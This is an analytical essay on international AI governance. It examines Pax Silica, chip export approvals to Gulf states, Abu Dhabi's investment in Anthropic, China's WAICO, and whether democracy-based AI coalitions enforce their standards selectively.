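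A second, larger group of countries signed a joint statement on AI at the Pax Silica summit in June 2026. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) put the number at 35, and ITIF says the statement is about expanding access to AI and encouraging its use. Countries could sign it without joining Pax Silica. Italy did so in June, as Decode39's *Italy joins AI Opportunity declaration at Pax Silica Summit* reported, and signed the main declaration at the end of July.

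MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the declaration as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Amodei wants a very different coalition, one that would coordinate mandatory safety testing of the most powerful models. Governments that joined Pax Silica have not agreed to his standards on safety or repression.

On 15 November 2026, a smaller group signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity (full title from Open Magazine). Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) says the declaration sets out a "common understanding" of which technologies and infrastructure need protection. It also proposes five working groups, on policy frameworks, AI adoption, supply chains, security hubs and resilience.

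*UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the ten signatories: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the Emirates and the United Kingdom. Two Gulf monarchies are in this inner group, while Germany and the other EU members are not. This may only reflect when countries joined, because the ten were also the first to sign the original declaration. Still, these governments will discuss how to protect sensitive technology, and the United States evidently trusts Qatar and the Emirates enough for them to take part.

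Gulf money may also help pay for Pax Silica's projects. Bean describes a proposed investment fund that would draw on Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and Abu Dhabi's state fund Mubadala. He notes that the initiative had produced few concrete results when he wrote.

### Advanced chips for the Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The United States has required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to the Gulf since 2023, largely because it feared that China would obtain the chips or use them remotely. In May 2025, during Trump's visit to the region, the Emirates and the United States announced plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts of power. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. About a fifth would go to G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and the rest to American companies building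 data centres there.

That figure was a planned maximum, and the approvals that Microsoft and the U.S. Commerce Department disclosed in November 2025 were much smaller. Humain, in the table below, is an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund.

| Approved | Recipient | Maximum quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Under Biden | Microsoft, for use in the Emirates | Equivalent of 21,500 A100 chips |
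| September 2025 | Microsoft, for use in the Emirates | Equivalent of 60,400 more A100 chips |
| November 2025 | G42, Emirates | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300 chips |
| November 2025 | Humain, Saudi Arabia | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300 chips |

The rows are not directly comparable because a GB300 is many times more powerful than an A100, which dates from 2020. The approvals for G42 and Humain were also a bigger political step because those chips went to Gulf companies instead of an American company operating there.

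The Commerce Department made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which its export control bureau would monitor. G42 had already made concessions to get American technology. Before Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in 2024, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies. Microsoft and G42 gave the American and Emirati governments assurances about security and the responsible use of AI.

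The bargain also involved investment. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that the first licences under the May agreement followed Emirati plans to invest a matching amount in the United States. The Commerce Department did not mention elections or limits on domestic surveillance in its announcement the next month.

### Abu Dhabi's investment in Anthropic

Gulf governments also own stakes in the companies that build the most advanced AI. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investment company, invested in OpenAI and xAI in 2024. According to The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, it then joined two Anthropic funding rounds in 2026. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February and $65 billion in May, when investors valued it at $965 billion.

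The Intercept accuses Anthropic of a double standard. In a policy paper that May, the company argued that democracies must lead in AI and that the United States and its allies had to stay ahead of authoritarian governments. The paper did not mention that one such government, the United Arab Emirates, had a stake in Anthropic. The UAE bans political parties, and Freedom House scores it 18 out of 100 for freedom.

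MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the Emirates' national security chief and also chairs G42. In 2020 Bill Marczak of the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab linked him to operations that hacked and spied on dissidents. Marczak also linked Tahnoun, through G42, to ToTok, a messaging app that reportedly let the Emirati government monitor its users. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that Anthropic's investor made the company's arguments against authoritarianism look cynical, but he agrees with Anthropic that the United States should restrict chip exports to China.

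Amodei explained why he was seeking Gulf money in a 2025 memo to staff, which Wired obtained. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on, and that Anthropic would gain "a very large benefit" from the capital. He conceded that the investment would enrich "dictators" and might give them "some soft power" over the company. He expected accusations of hypocrisy, which he called a "Comms Headache" and blamed on commentators who he believed did not understand the issues.

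According to Wired, the memo also distinguished between accepting Gulf investment and building data centres in the Gulf, a distinction The Intercept leaves out. Amodei still opposed building large data centres for training AI there, because control of the hardware could give authoritarian governments military power or leverage over democracies. He thought a purely financial stake was much less dangerous, and he planned to refuse if investors asked for more.

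That distinction is reasonable, since a shareholder with a small stake cannot switch off a data centre or copy a model, and The Intercept accepts that MGX's influence is probably limited. But Anthropic took MGX's money twice in four months, and an investor has influence beyond its votes when the company expects to need it again. The investment also fits poorly with Amodei's essay. He wants countries outside the coalition to find their position less and less attractive, but Abu Dhabi will share in Anthropic's profits without having to give up any AI surveillance.

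In May 2025 OpenAI launched a programme to help other countries build data centres and to spread what it called "democratic AI". Its first partner was the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy.

### Which of these are selective enforcement

Pax Silica has no democracy clause, so it cannot be enforcing one selectively. Admitting the Emirates is consistent with its aim of securing supply chains. People can still object that this helps a repressive government, but they cannot fairly say that the Emirates were excused from a condition imposed on others. Canada's absence supports this reading, since a club for democracies would be unlikely to leave it out.

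The approvals of chip exports to the Emirates come closer to selective enforcement. When the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, it cited China's military modernisation and its use of AI for human rights abuses. The first reason does not apply to the Emirates, which are not a military rival of the United States. The second does, given the reports of hacking and surveillance, but it does not seem to have affected the approvals. This suggests a double standard on human rights, but it is not selective enforcement of a democracy clause, because neither decision depended on how the government came to power.

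Anthropic's investment does not fit the definition either. The company has argued for a policy but does not administer a rule that bars undemocratic investors, so the charge against it is better described as hypocrisy.

One of Anthropic's own rules is easier to criticize. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies more than half owned by firms from countries where it does not sell its products, such as China. It said authoritarian governments can force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. The Emirati government could presumably do the same, and its national security chief runs G42. But Anthropic sells in the Emirates, so the rule does not cover Emirati companies. The Intercept found internet records suggesting that both G42 and MGX had set up access to Anthropic's tools. The rule is selective because it leaves out a valued partner to which its stated reason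 seems to apply. Anthropic could reply that China is a far more capable rival, but that argument concerns rivalry rather than authoritarian control.

A coalition that claimed authority because its members were democracies would be in a weaker position than Pax Silica. Suppose Amodei's coalition admitted the Emirates after they signed a promise not to use AI for repression, while their security services kept monitoring dissidents. If the coalition then rejected an equally repressive country with no money or data centres to offer, that would be selective enforcement in the full sense. The founders would also be judging an applicant whose money they wanted, much as Washington judged Thailand's 2019 election while hoping to keep an ally.

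The coalition in *The Compute Coalition* could partly avoid selective enforcement by keeping the Gulf states as outside partners, since it would not have to call them democracies or certify that they met any standard. But if its members gave democracies preferential access to chips and then made an exception for the Emirates, they would have to explain why other undemocratic countries did not qualify.

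Forethought's project would be the least exposed to selective enforcement of a democracy clause, because countries don't have to be democratic to join it or stay in good standing. If a Gulf state trained a forbidden model and kept its benefits, that would still be selective enforcement, but of a safety rule. The project would also attract complaints about fairness, since Forethought admits that its choice of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people.

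### Whether partnership keeps the Gulf away from China

Supporters of these deals argue that the Gulf states will build AI with someone, and that the United States should make sure that partner is not China. Their best example is G42, which gave up Chinese equipment and investments to work with Microsoft. The United States could attach security conditions to its chips only because it was willing to sell them. Bean similarly warns that countries may turn to less secure AI if the American coalition offers them no clear benefits.

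An American refusal might not isolate the Gulf states from other democracies. France and the Emirates are already planning an MGX-backed AI data centre venture worth more than $30 billion.

China's ability to replace American chips is limited for now. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it produced only 1 to 4 per cent as many AI chips as the United States in 2025 and would produce 1 to 2 per cent as many in 2026. The Emirates could not run a five-gigawatt campus on the chips China could spare. They could still use Chinese models, buy Chinese surveillance systems or wait for Chinese factories to catch up, so the risk is real but develops more slowly than the argument suggests. China's limited supply also gives the United States room to ask for more than security conditions, since Gulf governments have few other places to buy advanced chips in bulk.

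The argument is a good reason to sell chips to the Emirates under supervision, but it does not justify giving the country a vote in an organisation that claims to represent democracies, or building so many data centres there that the organisation cannot do without them.

The cost of relying less on the Gulf may be modest. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the value of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries, and the Emirates ranked first, about 3.5 per cent ahead of the United States. That is a difference of about $350 million over the data centre's lifetime, based on a value of roughly $10 billion in the United States. Most of the advantage comes from speed, as a typical project takes 22 months in the Emirates and 24 in the United States. The United States would rank first if it built nine months faster.

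Those estimates leave out the recent war. A short conflict that caused six months of delay and raised insurance costs would put the Emirates 1.7 per cent behind the United States, and a longer one would put them 7.8 per cent behind. The Gulf countries could not host most of the world's AI in any case, because they generated only about 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, compared with 4,300 in the United States and 1,900 in India.

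Gulf investors are harder to replace quickly because they can commit large sums without persuading voters or many shareholders. But democracies have plenty of capital too. Norway's sovereign wealth fund is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's, and American stock markets are by far the largest in the world.

The Emirates currently need American chips more than the United States needs Emirati data centres, but that could change as more data centres open in the Gulf. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that a country or bloc with even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI computing power could do real harm by threatening to take it offline. If companies in the coalition came to depend on Emirati data centres, suspending the Emirates would interrupt those companies' services, giving the coalition a new reason to overlook a violation. The coalition would do better to agree on conditions, and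 on who judges whether they are met, before the chips arrive.

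## How excluded and non-aligned states would respond to an uneven AI regime

An AI regime that admitted only democracies but made an exception for the Emirates would still exclude other undemocratic states. Some of them have minerals, electricity or markets that AI companies want, and any of them could host a dangerous system. Critics expect these states to notice the exception and stop cooperating. No such regime exists yet, so nobody can observe whether they would. The closest available evidence is from 2026, when many governments joined an American AI body, a Chinese one, or both.

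### How a double standard could cost the regime cooperation

The argument has five steps, and some have much better evidence than others.

1. The regime admits an undemocratic partner, or sells it chips, while rejecting another state for being undemocratic. No AI coalition has done this, because none has a democracy clause. But when India joined Pax Silica in February 2026, a month after Qatar and the Emirates, Open's *India Joins Pax Silica Declaration at Global AI Impact Summit* (2026) wrote of cooperation among "trusted democratic partners".
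2. The rejected state concludes that the test really measures alignment with the United States. There is decent evidence that people would think so. Surveys outside the West found widespread distrust of Western governments, and the sanctions data suggest that a pro-Western foreign policy does protect a state from punishment.
3. It takes the regime's rules less seriously. The evidence here is thin. An American accusation against Russia slightly reduced support for sanctions among the public in four countries, but nobody has measured such an effect on governments.
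4. It turns to another supplier or forum. Many states joined a Chinese AI body in 2026, but there is little evidence that unfairness was their reason.
5. The regime loses something it needed from that state, such as inspections, minerals or help with export controls. The closest precedent is Pakistan, which blocked talks on a nuclear treaty after India's exemption, though it had security reasons as well.

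As with other double standards, resentment may not lead to action, since a government can think a regime unfair and still stay in it for access to chips.

States can also resent a regime that treats all outsiders alike. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only the G7 members were party to all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, while a hundred other states were party to none. Okolo and Raji (2026) argue in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that Western-led frameworks are spreading even though most developing countries did not help write them. These countries' priorities can also differ. The African Union's AI strategy, for example, treats electronic waste and data centres' strain on water supplies as a main category of risk. Applying a democracy test consistently would not answer the complaint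 about exclusion, because the same countries would still have no part in writing the rules.

### The Chinese alternative

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) gives excluded and non-aligned states an alternative to an uneven AI regime. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), the agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter and to AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the ceremony, but Caixin Global (2026) notes that the organisation operates outside the UN system.

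Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July. The table gives the 37 members that SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) listed in early August. SESEC monitors Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies.

| Region | Members in early August 2026 |
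|---|---|
| Asia (16, counting Russia) | Brunei, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam |
| Africa (13) | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Zambia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean (5) | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
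| Europe (3) | Belarus, Georgia, Serbia |

The number had reached 38 by 19 August, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. It was still 38 in November, when China's legislature ratified the agreement. Mchunu (2026), in *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*, reports a Foreign Ministry spokesman saying that China was taking the lead in ratifying and would now work to get the organisation physically running. So far, joining WAICO has required little of governments beyond signing a document.

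The member list only partly fits the idea of a refuge for states that would fail a democracy test. It includes Sudan and Myanmar, which were still under the US coup law's ban in September 2025. But it also includes Brazil, South Africa, Senegal and Dominica, which hold competitive elections and would have a good chance of passing. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, whose rulers have been among the loudest critics of unequal sanctions, were not on the list.

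WAICO's main political appeal is to sovereignty. SESEC reports that any state may join and that the organisation promises to respect national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity". A week after the signing, China published a position paper on cyber governance that it also took to a UN meeting in New York. In the paper, as quoted by Stanciuc, China said that countries "should respect each other's digital sovereignty" and choose their own technological paths. For a ruler who took power in a coup, this is a promise that nobody will ask about the coup. An elected government may instead take it to mean, for example, a right to keep its citizens' data at home or to depend less on American companies.

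The practical offer is training, joint research and help matching countries that need AI with suppliers. A Council of members makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out.

### A study of fifteen AI bodies

In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared the planned organisation with fourteen other AI governance bodies and texts, mainly by how they admit members and what they prioritise. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Their draft dates from June 2026, before WAICO was founded, so they coded its stated design rather than its conduct.

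They found that four of the fifteen admit members by shared values, four are open to any state, and the rest are regional, limited to a group, or selective about members' capabilities. To measure priorities they used an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

Each term is 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how much the body emphasises it, so the index can range from −2 to +3. They also gave a body one point each for having a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The table shows some of the results.

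| Body or text | Who may join | Orientation | Formal structure (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Any state | +1.5 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI governance | Members of the group | +2.0 | 1 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel on AI | Any state | 0.0 | 3 |
| Global Partnership on AI | States with shared values | −1.0 | 4 |
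| Council of Europe AI convention | States with shared values | −1.5 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | EU members | −2.0 | 5 |

On this coding, only WAICO and the Chinese initiative it grew out of combine completely open membership with a strong emphasis on sovereignty and development. Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would be the first standing organisation to do so. They did not check whether independent coders would produce the same scores. They also scored WAICO from a founding announcement but several of its rivals from negotiated legal texts, which tend to be more specific and less sweeping.

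The draft predicted that WAICO's members would be mostly developing countries absent from Western-led bodies, that it would set no political condition for entry, and that few of its members would belong to the Global Partnership on AI. Checked against the August list, all three predictions have broadly held. None of the 37 members is in the OECD, the club of mostly rich economies. SESEC reports no political condition. Only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia also joined the Global Partnership. But the first two predictions were fairly safe, because China had been advertising open membership for a year.

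All four bodies that admit members by shared values emphasise rights and safety more than sovereignty and development. A state that fails the values test is therefore also excluded from their safety discussions, which is a problem if that state is building powerful AI. International safety discussions can include such states. The 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England emphasised safety as much as the Global Partnership did, and China attended and signed its declaration.

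### The American letter

On 14 August 2026, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 countries that signed the June statement on AI. Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) says that the United States was preparing to warn them that they would be shut out of its coalition if they also joined China's. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the draft as saying, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The draft did not name China. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites an American official who found it hard to see how a country could be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining an initiative China had designed to promote another.

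The text the 35 countries had signed contains no such demand. In the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, the signatories "affirm a shared vision" and a commitment to "trusted partnership". The draft letter would have made this loose declaration exclusive after countries had already signed it.

As reported, the condition concerned alignment, not elections. The Emirates could meet it by staying out of WAICO, while Brazil, an elected democracy, would have to leave. Critics expect rejected states to suspect that an American-led coalition cares more about loyalty than democracy, and American officials were preparing to put that preference in writing. An openly stated alignment test is not a double standard, but it would become one if the governments applying it later claimed to be defending democracy.

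China replied that forcing countries to choose sides would hold back progress and serve nobody's interests, according to *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026), a ChinaTechNews summary. The State Department would not comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". Reuters could not establish when the letter would go out or whether its wording would change first, and it remains unclear whether Washington sent it.

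### States that keep ties with both sides

Kazakhstan prompted the letter. It joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement in July, and it was the only country known to have joined both. American officials had reason to worry about this dual membership, because Kazakhstan has large reserves of minerals needed for advanced chips and China has already restricted mineral exports during its trade dispute with the United States.

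President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev explained his position in Shanghai the day after the signing, saying, "No country should remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence." *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes him and says that Kazakhstan needs technology from both powers and wants a say in the rules. Alimzhanov (2026), in *Kazakhstan’s Pax Silica Accession Bodes Well for Foreign Investment*, treats the American membership mainly as a signal to investors. Neither explanation depends on a grievance about fairness.

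Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO* says Kazakhstan was reportedly being asked to choose a side. It does not seem to have done so, as *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Kemelova, 9 November 2026) still described partnerships with both. Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology later that month, but neither did 14 other members of Pax Silica, so this is not evidence that it was punished.

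If Washington adopts a rule against dual membership, Kazakhstan will be its first test. There is no second violator yet, so sparing Kazakhstan for its minerals would be selective enforcement only if Washington later expelled a less strategically valuable country for the same violation.

Other governments hedge in ways that would not break such a rule. India and the United Arab Emirates belong to BRICS, the group of large emerging economies whose leaders called in July 2025 for AI governance centred on the United Nations. Both joined Pax Silica a few months later. Kenya joined the American-led network of AI safety institutes in 2024 and later signed the WAICO agreement. Indonesia belongs to WAICO but not to Pax Silica, though Bean reports that the second phase of an American project to modernise ports and customs is due to include Indonesia.

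Shkurti Özdemir (2026) argues in *WAICO confronts Pax Silica* that the two bodies recruit from different levels of the same supply chain rather than from rival ideological camps. That describes Kazakhstan well, since it sells minerals to one side and wants technology from both, but it describes Japan or Cuba less well.

### What states get from joining

Governments often have practical reasons for choosing a forum. When Ethiopia became a founding member of WAICO, its technology ministry cited its commitment to AI and its wish for stronger global partnerships. The announcement, as reported in *Ethiopia Joins World AI Cooperation Organization as Founding Member* (Addamah, 2026), does not mention Western double standards. A ministry is unlikely to air grievances when announcing a new partnership, so the omission is weak evidence that Ethiopia had none, but the announcement does not support the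 view that resentment drove the decision.

Kazakhstan is better evidence because the American coalition had admitted it despite its lack of free elections, and it joined the Chinese coalition about three weeks later. It would have had a reason to join even if the United States had treated every undemocratic applicant the same way. So would Brazil and South Africa, which no democracy clause had excluded.

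An unfair regime might still keep its members if it controls something they cannot get elsewhere. China makes too few advanced chips to replace American ones in bulk, so a state that wants a large data centre has reason to tolerate unfair treatment. A state that only wants to use AI can download cheap Chinese models with published weights without joining any organisation. Stanciuc says these models are taking business from American companies. A democracy-restricted AI regime would therefore have most influence over states that plan to build large data centres, and much less over the many that do not.

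An open forum can also be selective in practice. WAICO says that any state may join, but China does not recognise Taiwan as a state, so Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, has no realistic way to join. WAICO's Council decides which outsiders may observe. ChinaTechNews reports that China has considered restricting foreign access to its models, and it is unclear whether WAICO members would be exempt. SESEC calls it an open question whether the organisation will produce real pluralism or spread Chinese-led standards.

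WAICO may also have trouble upholding its own principles. It promises to respect sovereignty, but Russia signed as a founding member while occupying part of Ukraine.

### Ryan's criticism of a coalition of democracies

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), Jordan Ryan, a former United Nations official, objects less to uneven treatment than to exclusion. He supports Amodei's call for mandatory testing of powerful models but thinks a coalition of democracies is the wrong way to do it internationally. A biological weapon made with an AI system's help would threaten people regardless of their government's alliances. Inspectors need access to wherever the risks are, he argues, but a coalition can inspect only countries already friendly to it. He also thinks states will cooperate with rules only if they had some part in writing them, and notes that developing countries appear in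 Amodei's essay once, as recipients of benefits.

His point about inspection is hard to answer. If an excluded state trained a dangerous model, the coalition would have no right to inspect it, even if the coalition treated its own members fairly. Amodei could reply that the coalition would deny such a state the chips it needed, but that works only while the coalition controls the supply.

Ryan's argument about legitimacy is less secure because it relies on the nuclear precedent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did bring in rivals as well as friends, as he says, but it also favours the five recognised nuclear powers. Nearly every country joined anyway, partly to get help with civilian nuclear technology. An openly unequal AI regime might also attract wide membership if it offered as much in return.

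Ryan acknowledges that verification may not work. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention after years of negotiation. He concludes that governments should start designing AI inspections early. He also proposes a UN General Assembly process on verification and a certifying body whose authority extends beyond any one coalition. The states most exposed to biological and cyber attack, he argues, should have a central role in setting standards.

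### Remedies and their costs

A published test would address the vagueness of "duly elected", which let American officials treat Niger in 2010 and Guinea in 2021 differently. It would need a clear cut-off, which the EU's condition for lending to Egypt lacks. A regime could use outside ratings, such as those of Freedom House, but it would lose partners. Excluding countries rated "Not Free" would remove three members of Pax Silica, and admitting only those rated "Free" would also remove India and Singapore. Because Freedom House is American, its ratings would also do little to reassure a state that is already suspicious of an American test.

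A deadline for findings, which would have forced a ruling on Egypt, would need a default in case officials missed it. For example, the regime could automatically pause new chip deliveries if nobody had ruled on a coup after 30 days. A deadline would also leave less time for diplomacy. A forced early finding on Niger could have ended American efforts to reverse the coup. A hurried official who wants to protect a partner may also find that there was no coup.

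A separate problem is that whoever judges a country's democracy has interests of its own, as Washington did when it ruled on Thailand's 2019 election. An independent body could make the finding and leave the penalty to the members. People in four non-aligned countries trusted the International Criminal Court more than they trusted the United States, so they might also find an independent body's rulings more credible. But members would give up control over an embarrassing question, and a powerful member might not accept that for long. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, for example, stopped functioning in 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

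The easiest remedy is to publish the reasons for each waiver, which the United States did not do for Gabon. A regime could require this and have each waiver expire after a year. With an independent finding as well, the record on Egypt in 2013 might have shown that the army had overthrown an elected president and that the United States was continuing aid because of the Suez Canal and Israel. Egypt would have received the same money, and other governments would have understood the rule. But they would also have seen the value of an exemption and might have asked for their own, as Pakistan did after India received a nuclear exemption.

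Excluded states would have more reason to cooperate if they could see how to get in, as Slovakia could with the EU in the 1990s. An AI regime could publish the steps and offer benefits along the way, such as observer status or access to safety research. But it would have to admit applicants that met the criteria, including some it distrusted. It would also have to enforce a ban on coup leaders, or they could qualify by winning an election, as in Gabon and Guinea.

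The most radical change would be to drop regime type as a criterion and judge states by how they handle AI. Members might have to allow safety tests of large models, report serious accidents and prove where their chips are. The Emirati company G42 has already proposed a similar system. According to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026), it would replace periodic audits with continuous cryptographic tracking of where American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. Such a condition is easier to check than the fairness of an election. It also suits G42, because an Emirati data centre could meet it regardless of how the government treated its critics.

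If membership depended on conduct rather than democracy, China could qualify if it accepted inspection, even though a secure, well-tested system can still help a police state monitor dissidents. Admitting China would defeat much of the purpose for Amodei, who wants to keep dictatorships from controlling the most powerful AI. Ryan would count it as an advantage, because a state that might cause a disaster would be inside the system. Criteria based on conduct would not end favouritism either. Chesterman notes that many governments quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons because they sympathised with its cause, despite widespread fears about such weapons becoming normal.

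The two aims may need separate institutions, as with nuclear weapons, where NATO existed alongside an inspection agency that included its adversaries. One body could set safety rules and inspect any state willing to join. A smaller coalition could decide who gets the best chips and admit that it is choosing trusted partners. The safety body would need the consent of rivals and would probably work slowly. The coalition would have to stop presenting its membership as a judgement about democracy, and its leaders might be more reluctant to do that than to give up chips.
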